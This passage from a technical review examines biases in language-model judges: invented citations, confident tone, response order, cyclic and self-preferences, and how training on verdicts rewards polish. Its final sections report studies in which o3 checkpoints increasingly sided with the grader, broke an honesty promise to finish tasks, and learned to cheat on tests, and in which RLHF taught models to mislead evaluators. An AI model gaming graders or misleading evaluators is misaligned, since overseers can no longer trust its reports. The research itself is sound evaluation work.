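The same paper tested invented citations on ordinary user questions, where the better response is the one marked as preferred in a preference dataset. Most of its detailed figures are for typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. A typical one chose the better response 66% of the time without a citation, 41% when that response carried the citation, and 81% when the worse one did. Current language-model judges also chose the better response less often when it carried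 an invented citation. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrust may have been justified. But if an experimenter adds such a cue only to the worse response, this distrust will look like accuracy.

The experiments with explicit markers of certainty and doubt used judges from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 tests cover emotion and citations instead. It is therefore still unknown how current judges choose between a correct derivation that includes "I am not sure" and a wrong one stated firmly.

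### Human raters

People also trust assertive text more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and crowdworkers marked the errors in them. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

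The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a tone instruction, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Separate groups rated quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since better texts may also sound more assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence because the researchers could compare the crowdworkers' marks with an independent count.

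Markers had almost no effect on the human judges in the study by Lee and colleagues, who had the correct answer in front of them. The crowdworkers had to find the errors themselves, which takes much more effort. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that readers rely on tone mainly when checking is hard. It also supports Tan and colleagues' concern about labels from hurried voters.

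### When confidence is evidence

Confidence, like polish, can be a useful cue, because a writer who knows the subject has good reason to sound sure. This holds if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the writer is correct.

In the marker experiments, the researchers added markers without regard to whether the answers were correct, so judges could not use a confident tone to identify correct answers. A judge that had learned a real connection between confidence and accuracy would therefore look biased. That connection can justify some of the pairwise verdicts, but not the rejection of correct answers when the judge also had a reference answer.

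To interpret a phrase such as "I am confident" properly, a judge needs data on how often that writer is right when it uses the phrase on that kind of question. A judge comparing anonymous models lacks this data. If a careless model is right 60% of the time when it writes "I am confident" and a careful model is right 80% of the time when it writes "I am not sure", the careful model's answer is the right one in 73% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. A judge that interpreted these phrases the same way for every writer would favor the confident answer and usually choose wrongly in those pairs.

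Even when the writer is known, uncertainty markers are an unreliable guide to its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by asking the same question several more times and counting how many new responses contradicted the sentence. They averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given marker.

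A marker's average predicted the model's confidence in a new sentence with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. The order of the markers looked more stable, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a marker as a marker. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unmarked sentences included and 0.27 without them. A judge could therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but little from which phrase it uses.

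A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Training on verdicts that reward confident wording makes such wording a less reliable sign of correctness, and the same is true of polish.

If a judge finds that both responses are wrong, it can reasonably prefer the one that admits doubt, because that response is less likely to mislead the reader. The ordering in JudgeBench does not settle this case.

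## Controlled experiments on the order of the two responses

An order swap is the cleanest controlled experiment on a judge because, unlike a rewrite, it leaves both responses unchanged. If the verdict changes after a swap, the cause is either the order or random variation between runs.

### Four measures

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs, each with a response X and a response Y, in both orders and never declares a tie.

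| Pairs | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Flip? | Wins for the first response, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | X | X | no | 1 of 2 |
| 4–6 | Y | Y | no | 1 of 2 |
| 7–8 | X | Y | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 9–10 | Y | X | yes | 0 of 2 |

The verdict changes on four of the ten pairs, so the flip rate is 40%. The first response wins ten of the 20 comparisons, so a common measure of position bias, the distance between the first response's win rate and one half, is zero. If the judge had also picked the first response both times on pairs 9 and 10, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the first response would have won 14 comparisons and the position bias would be 0.20. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, because a pair with a stable verdict gives one win to each position.

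Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called preference fairness in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which shares only its main title with Soumik's paper. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one that always picks the second. If *p* pairs go to the first response in both orders and *r* pairs go to the second, the core of their formula is

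$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p}-p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p}=r-p$$

They then rescale the result to the range from −1 to +1. Without ties, preference fairness is therefore twice the position bias, with a sign showing the direction. It is 0 for the judge in the table and −0.4 for the variant that always favours the first response when its verdict flips.

A judge that chose at random would also flip its verdict often when the order was swapped, despite having no position bias. Repetition stability, the share of repeated runs in the same order that return the most common verdict, identifies such a judge. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran this kind of check on 100 JudgeBench pairs with four small open models. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. The perfect repetition was expected because they had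 turned off random sampling, but it rules out noise as the cause of the flips.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then asked three models to judge each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude's bias came partly from the assistants' labels, because renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2% and shifted its remaining bias towards the second answer. The test was deliberately hard, since two answers from one model are often equally good.

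*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed how much order could affect a comparison between models. With ChatGPT as the judge, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of 80 questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment.

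### How close the two responses are

Both groups found that order mattered much less when one response was clearly better. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. It was also consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs, compared with 36% of humanities pairs.

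Shi and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. On MT-Bench, the judges were consistent on 57% to 82% of pairs. GPT-4-Turbo resembled the judge in the ten-pair table, in that a quarter of its verdicts changed after a swap but its preference fairness was only 0.02. Every judge was more consistent when the two models differed more in quality.

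Part of that relationship, however, comes from how Shi and colleagues estimated the quality gap. They used the judge's own verdicts and counted each contradictory pair as half a win for each side. If a judge contradicted itself on every pair, the estimated gap would therefore be zero, whatever the true difference in quality.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by controlling where the answers came from. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the hard set Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Inconsistency roughly tripled on the hard set. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unstable preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People also contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs on complex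 tasks.

These results fit the earlier log-odds formula, in which position bias matters most when the judge finds little else to separate the responses.

### Order effects in 2026

Norman and colleagues measured position bias for 21 judges on MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured flip rates and test–retest reliability (agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance) for most of these judges. The table shows seven of them.

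| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test–retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.933 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.892 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.979 |
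| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.896 |

The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. Llama's rate more than tripled, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%, or seven or eight of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. A likely reason for this split is that many MT-Bench pairs have no clear winner, whereas every JudgeBench pair is supposed to have a correct response. A judge that can find the correct response is unlikely to change its verdict when the order is swapped, but one that can't is comparing two similar texts by the same model, so the order can easily decide its verdict. Zheng and colleagues probably saw stable verdicts on mathematics because their pairs came from models of very different ability.

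The position-bias figures are less trustworthy than the flip rates. Without ties, a judge's bias can't exceed half its flip rate, but Qwen's bias of 0.192 is larger than its flip rate of 0.189. Nine of the 17 judges with both measurements exceed this limit. Ties may explain this, since MT-Bench judges are allowed to declare them. If a tie counts as a comparison the first response didn't win, a judge with no position preference that declares ties 20% of the time has a first-response win rate of 40% and an apparent bias of 0.10. Norman and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties, so some of the larger values may partly reflect frequent ties.

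They also switched off or limited built-in reasoning, which probably made some judges less stable than in normal use. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning on and off. Reasoning made its verdicts more consistent after swaps and under every other bias tested. On a difficult set of chat questions, consistency rose by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the bias. Feng and colleagues found only a small improvement from deeper reasoning, so reasoning may not remove the problem when the responses are very close.

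The direction of the bias is even less predictable than its size. On pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and subtract the same amount on another.

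### Repeatable and still biased

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still favour one position, which Norman and colleagues call a "consistency–bias paradox". Their clearest example is Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench. Its test–retest reliability was 0.979, among the highest of any judge, yet it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order changed. The doubts about the position-bias figures don't affect this finding, because the flip rate alone establishes it. Shi and colleagues found a more extreme case in Claude 3 Haiku, which on DevBench gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeated runs but was consistent after a swap on only 23% of pairs.

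A judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be biased by the order of the responses, because each run presents the same text in the same order, so the order has the same effect each time. A strong effect even makes verdicts more repeatable. A judge that always picked the first response, for example, would have perfect test–retest reliability. An evaluator who checks a judge only by rerunning it could therefore mistake a strong position bias for reliability.

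### What to do when the two verdicts disagree

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one correct response. It picks the correct response in both orders on 60 pairs, picks the wrong one in both orders on 10, and changes its pick when the order is swapped on the other 30. Its score depends on how the evaluator counts those 30.

| Treatment of a contradiction | Score |
|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 60% |
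| Average the accuracy of the two orders | 75% |
| Call it a tie worth half a point | 75% |
| Call it a tie and leave ties out | 86%, on 70 pairs |
| Add up the judge's scores from both orders | between 60% and 90% |

Counting contradictions as errors suits a test of the judge, because it gives no credit for guesses. Leaving them out produces the highest score in this example, but only because it drops the pairs that were hardest for the judge. The effect can be large. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of 859 votes, which is the well-known figure, but on 66% of 1,343 votes when they included ties and counted contradictions as ties.

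When comparing models, counting contradictory verdicts from the two orders as a tie is cautious, because order alone then can't produce a win. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still follows this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. But the rule ignores how strongly the judge preferred each response. If a judge narrowly prefers X when X comes first and strongly prefers Y when Y comes first, Y is better supported overall. Adding up the scores, as in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024), gives the verdict to Y.

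Repeating a comparison in the same order seldom helps, because a stable judge gives the same verdict each time. Wang, Li and colleagues compared six runs in one order with three runs in each order, which cost the same. Using both orders raised ChatGPT's agreement with human labels from 55.6% to 58.7% and GPT-4's from 60.9% to 62.5%, but GPT-4's gain amounts to only about one of the 80 questions.

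When ranking many models, showing each pair of responses once in a random order takes fewer judgments than showing it in both orders. Position bias then tends to average out across pairs, although any single verdict may still depend on the order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates position bias within the statistical model that produces the ranking. Swapping or shuffling the order does not remove any preference the judge has for length or tone.

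### A flip as a sign of uncertainty

Evaluators can also use flips to choose which questions people should check. Wang, Li and colleagues sent people the 16 of 80 questions on which a judge's repeated verdicts, across both orders, varied most. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, or by nine questions. The human verdicts that replaced GPT-4's seem to have been the same labels used to measure agreement, which implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of the 16. It would have been wrong on about six of 16 questions chosen at random.

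A flip doesn't show which response is correct, though it is a good reason to distrust a weak judge's verdict. A stable verdict is more informative, but from a weak judge it is still poor evidence of correctness. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, the four small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap.

Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict flips from a single run, using the model's internal activations just before the verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, their predictor assigned the higher risk to the pair that would flip 62% to 85% of the time. This might let an evaluator swap only the risky pairs, but they didn't test how many judgments that would save, and the method requires access to those activations.

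Researchers disagree about whether flip rates are a good measure of a judge's quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues against this because inconsistent verdicts are concentrated in close pairs, which often matter least for recovering a ranking. Feng and colleagues found that judges with more stable preferences also scored better on tests with known answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 for the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. Both can be true, since more capable judges tend to be more consistent, but two judges' flip rates are comparable only on equally difficult pairs.

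The argument that close pairs matter little is also stronger for essays than for mathematics. Choosing the worse of two essays does little harm if they are nearly equal in quality. But two derivations can look almost identical to a judge when one is right and the other wrong, and choosing correctly between them matters a great deal in selection or training.

### Cyclic preferences

A judge can also contradict itself across three responses, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the cyclist problem, it might prefer the short correct answer to a medium-length wrong one because it detects the mistake, the medium-length answer to the long wrong one for being more concise, and the long wrong answer to the short correct one for being more detailed. Feng and colleagues call this change of criteria from pair to pair "situational preference". Asking judges to write a rubric first reduced contradictions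 after swaps by 16.1% and departures from a consistent ranking by 11.0%.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measures how often cycles occur on AlpacaEval instructions, with each preference averaged over both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models differed widely in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. Whichever models it compared, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, only slightly below the 25% expected from random choices.

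Position bias explains many of these cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, at least one of the three verdicts depended on the order for over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. But some of its cycles remained even where swapping the responses changed none of the three verdicts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also controlled for order and still found incoherent preferences that random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain.

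If a cycle includes both correct and incorrect responses, at least one verdict in it must have put an incorrect response above a correct one, because the cycle has to return from the incorrect responses to the correct ones. A judge that always put correctness first could therefore have cycles only among equally correct responses. But a lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge puts correctness first, because a judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle among responses of different lengths. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) warn that counting cycles can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

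Although cycles occurred on individual questions, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found none in the average win rates of 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline, and on average only 61% of models kept the same place when the baseline changed. Comparing every model with every other raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for length.

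A cycle does more damage when a knockout tournament selects one answer to a single problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Two of the responses meet in the first round, and the winner faces the third. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. The response that sits out the first round always wins the tournament, so the answer the user gets depends on the draw.

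## Observational evidence: what ordinary verdicts follow, and what training on them does

Controlled experiments show that length, layout, tone and order can change a verdict, but they don't measure how much these features matter when the answers haven't been altered. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed verdicts on unaltered solutions to mathematics problems.

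Eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote solutions to 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K, 254 multiple-choice questions from AQUA-RAT and 1,516 of the harder competition problems from MATH. The same models then judged the solutions in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to decide whether the first answer, the second, both or neither was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

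When exactly one answer was right, the two best judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, picked it in 66% to 80% of cases, depending on the dataset. Gemma 2 2B did about as well as guessing. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the right answer. The table gives examples with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, with each model's own accuracy on the dataset in brackets.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Dataset | Judge's accuracy | Verdicts |
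|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (64.5%) | Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (83.7%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (73.9%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (73.9%) | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (82.5%) | AQUA-RAT | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 27B (67.5%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (82.5%) | AQUA-RAT | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | Llama 3.1 70B (47.1%) | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

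Across all such groups, the gap in skill between the two candidates explained more than 78% of the variation in the judge's accuracy. When one candidate was much stronger, accuracy approached 100% if that candidate was right and often fell below 20% if the weaker one was right. The low figures come from small samples, because a weak model is rarely right where a strong one is wrong. The first row has more verdicts than MATH has questions, so the counts evidently include both orders of each pair of answers, and 20 verdicts cover only about ten questions.

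Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards better models, and suggest that better models write more convincingly. That may be part of the explanation, but the judge could also call both answers correct, and did so in about half of all its judgments, so an accuracy of 15% doesn't mean that it chose the wrong answer 85% of the time. In the table's last row, the judge itself had written the wrong answers.

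Differences in question difficulty could also produce much of this pattern, even if style had no effect. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. The judge and one candidate are strong models that each solve 99% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, while a weak candidate solves 50% and 5%. Within each difficulty level, the three models' successes are independent. When only the strong candidate is right, the judge can solve the question itself 95% of the time. When only the weak candidate is right, the question is probably hard, and the judge can solve it only 37% of the time. A judge that ignored wording and compared each answer with its own would therefore look biased towards the stronger model.

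### Predicting verdicts from wording

To look for an effect of wording more directly, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from the two solutions. Classifiers using weighted word counts predicted 71% to 76% of verdicts correctly. Those using sequences of 5 to 13 parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective, which record a text's grammatical structure but not its words, predicted 69% to 73%.

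The right baseline for these figures is the score for always predicting "both correct", about 50% to 55%, so wording added roughly 15 to 26 points. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from wording. The vocabulary reveals whether a problem comes from GSM8K, where most answers are right, or from MATH, where many are wrong. Writing habits can also reveal which model wrote a solution, and some models are right far more often than others. The paper's inference that the judges decide largely independently of the reasoning is therefore too strong.

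It would help to know how well the same features predict which answers are correct. If they predicted correctness as well as they predicted the verdicts, the result would not be evidence of bias. The paper also doesn't report whether all the verdicts on one question went into the same half of the data. If they didn't, the classifiers could have recognised questions from training. The controlled rewrites described earlier are better evidence that wording affects verdicts, because they change the wording and keep the question the same.

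### Why the same judge can rank well and select badly

The judges were much better at comparing models than at choosing answers. All four large judges consistently picked the more accurate model's answers more often, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of model pairs. But when Stephan and colleagues used the judge's choices as final answers, accuracy exceeded that of the better candidate model by an average of only 0.3 percentage points with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 with Qwen 2.5 14B.

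A judge's verdicts can rank two models correctly and still select fewer right answers than always choosing the stronger model would. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. Both are right on 55, only A on 25, only B on 5, and neither on 15. The judge picks the right answer 95% of the time when only A is right, and 15% of the time when only B is right. On average, it then prefers A on 28 of the 30 questions where exactly one model is right, so it ranks A above B. It picks the right answer on 82% of those 30 questions, but on only 79.5 of all 100, slightly fewer than the 80 it would get by always choosing A.

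A judge can improve on the better model only by choosing the weaker model's answer when it is right, and these judges did worst in those cases. On average, a majority vote over the two models' answers and the judge model's own answer did at least as well as letting the judge choose between the two.

These models are from 2024. The best judges of 2026 do far better on JudgeBench, so they should show less of this pattern on school and competition mathematics. But the argument about difficulty still applies to problems they find hard.

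### Self-preference on questions with known answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. A judge can prefer its own answers without recognising them, for instance because it favours its own writing style. It can also prefer them because they are correct.

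*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming). Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. On mathematics questions where exactly one answer was right, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

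Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponent is right. If its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picks itself in 94 of those and in 3.4 of the other 4, then its self-preference is correct about 97% of the time. The remaining errors hardly affect a comparison with weak opponents, but they matter much more against an equally strong one, because each model then has the wrong answer in about half the pairs.

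In this part of the study, the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Reasoning step by step lowered their rate of undeserved choices, and judges distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, had the lowest rates.

But a judge that picks its own wrong answer may only be failing to see the mistake, as it might in anyone's work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. Where a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s* is the probability that the judge prefers the first of two answers, the excess due to authorship is

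$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer, reference answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer, reference answer})$$

Here the reference answer is a competing model's better answer. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, about 90% of the undeserved self-preference also appeared when another model had written the wrong answer. The table shows some results on questions with known answers.

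| Judge and dataset | Probability of choosing own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 points | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
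| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 99 |

Judges vary widely around the 90% average. For Qwen 2.5 72B on mathematics and Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, more than a third of the original effect remains. Several weaker judges have a negative excess, meaning that they were harder on their own mistakes than on other models'. Self-preference therefore seems real in some strong models, but much smaller than the raw figures suggest. With the control in place, reasoning before the verdict no longer consistently reduced self-preference, and it tended to increase it in Qwen models. In the earlier study, reasoning may have helped mainly by revealing mistakes, whichever model had made them.

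The same failure to detect mistakes probably explains most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in accuracy on the JudgeBench pairs built from its own answers. Self-preference could not have contributed, because the model wrote both answers in each pair.

### Self-preference on open-ended questions

Self-preference is much harder to separate from quality without an answer key. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two for 20 models on 100 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every response out of ten, and treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They counted how often each judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by two other models.

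Eight models favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral, so self-preference is not universal among language models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Self-preference had no clear relation to the quality of a model's own responses.

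The baseline is the rate at which a judge consistently picks one designated response from a pair written by two other models. Since either response could be the designated one, the expected rate is half the share of pairs with consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's preferences. The baseline therefore can't remove the effect of general preferences, such as one for long answers, as it is meant to. A judge that favors long lists and also writes them will choose its own responses more often than the baseline, even if it would favor another model's long lists just as much. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference against the verdicts of other models, likewise found that response style and a judge's later training both influenced self-preference.

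The definition of equal quality is also loose. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the responses, so in some "equal" pairs one response was probably better than the other. Three human experts agreed with the classification for 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

Yang, Hu and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority vote. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. On a reasoning question, accuracy gets only one of the five votes, so a wrong answer that seemed deeper, clearer and more relevant would win even if the judge had correctly marked it as less accurate.

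Current models show signs of the same problem on professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff judged which work was better, so the standard is expert opinion rather than an answer key. The comparison with human work also can't show whether the models prefer their own output or model-written text in general.

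### Bias inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for bias in judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a text. They added seven kinds of cue to answers to 4,500 questions, including mathematics and science questions, without changing the content. Some cues were only labels, such as "GPT-4:" before the answer or a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Others added a citation or a few explanatory phrases. The judges scored single responses from 1 to 10, but these cues also occur in pairwise judging.

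For three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, they then took these steps:

1. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, with and without the cue.
2. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points.
3. From the differences in activations they estimated a direction for each kind of bias.
4. They added that direction to the activations for unaltered answers, or subtracted it for altered ones, and let the model finish its judgment.

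Adding the direction reproduced the biased scores even though the text contained no cue, and subtracting it moved biased scores back towards the original. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Stephan and colleagues could not obtain this kind of causal evidence from word patterns. However, the researchers found the directions using only cases where the cue had worked, and they don't claim that this is the only way the judge normally reaches its biased scores.

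The activations also helped to predict when a cue would lower a score. In 82% of comparisons on three benchmarks kept out of training, a simple predictor using the activations ranked a response whose score would fall as riskier than one whose score would hold. For a predictor using only the text, the figure was about 63%. An evaluator could use such predictions to send doubtful verdicts to a person, but only for models whose activations are accessible.

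As in most of the controlled rewrites, the cue didn't change how correct each answer was, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias could make a judge prefer a wrong derivation to a right one.

### Training on verdicts

When a judge's verdicts serve as a training reward, the effects of even a slight preference can accumulate. The earlier log-odds formula roughly shows how strong this effect is. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and, independently, half are polished, and a judge compares random pairs. Being right adds *c* to an answer's log-odds of winning, and being polished adds *s*.

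| Reward | Winners that are right | Winners that are polished |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on an easy question (*c* = 2, *s* = 1) | 68% | 59% |
| Judge on a hard question (*c* = 0.5, *s* = 1) | 56% | 61% |
| Perfect answer check | 100% | 50% |

On the hard question, training on the verdicts pushes the model towards polish about twice as strongly as towards correctness. An answer check that accepts only right answers does not reward polish, but it does reward right answers reached by invalid steps, which a judge that reads the working might reject.

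The pairs used in training usually come from one model, and such pairs are hard to judge. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 49.5% of the time when it compared two solutions by Qwen 2.5 72B to the same MATH problem, exactly one of which was correct. A stronger judge would do better, but as the trained model improves, the problems on which its attempts still disagree also get harder.

Models' answers tended to grow longer in early preference training. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback made models better at convincing time-limited evaluators but not better at the tasks. The evaluators were people, so the study isn't direct evidence about language-model judges, but it shows that training can make wrong answers harder to detect.

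A model can come to match a judge's preferences without representing the judge, because longer answers win more often. It can also learn to work out what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this second possibility, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

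Such behaviour is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore set the two in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one behaviour and another authority preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences exchanged. If *R* is the rate of a behaviour, their measure is

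$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, other against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, other for})$$

where logit means log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership preferred task completion. An early version broke it 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. The difference in log-odds between the two cases was about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

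The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on software tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

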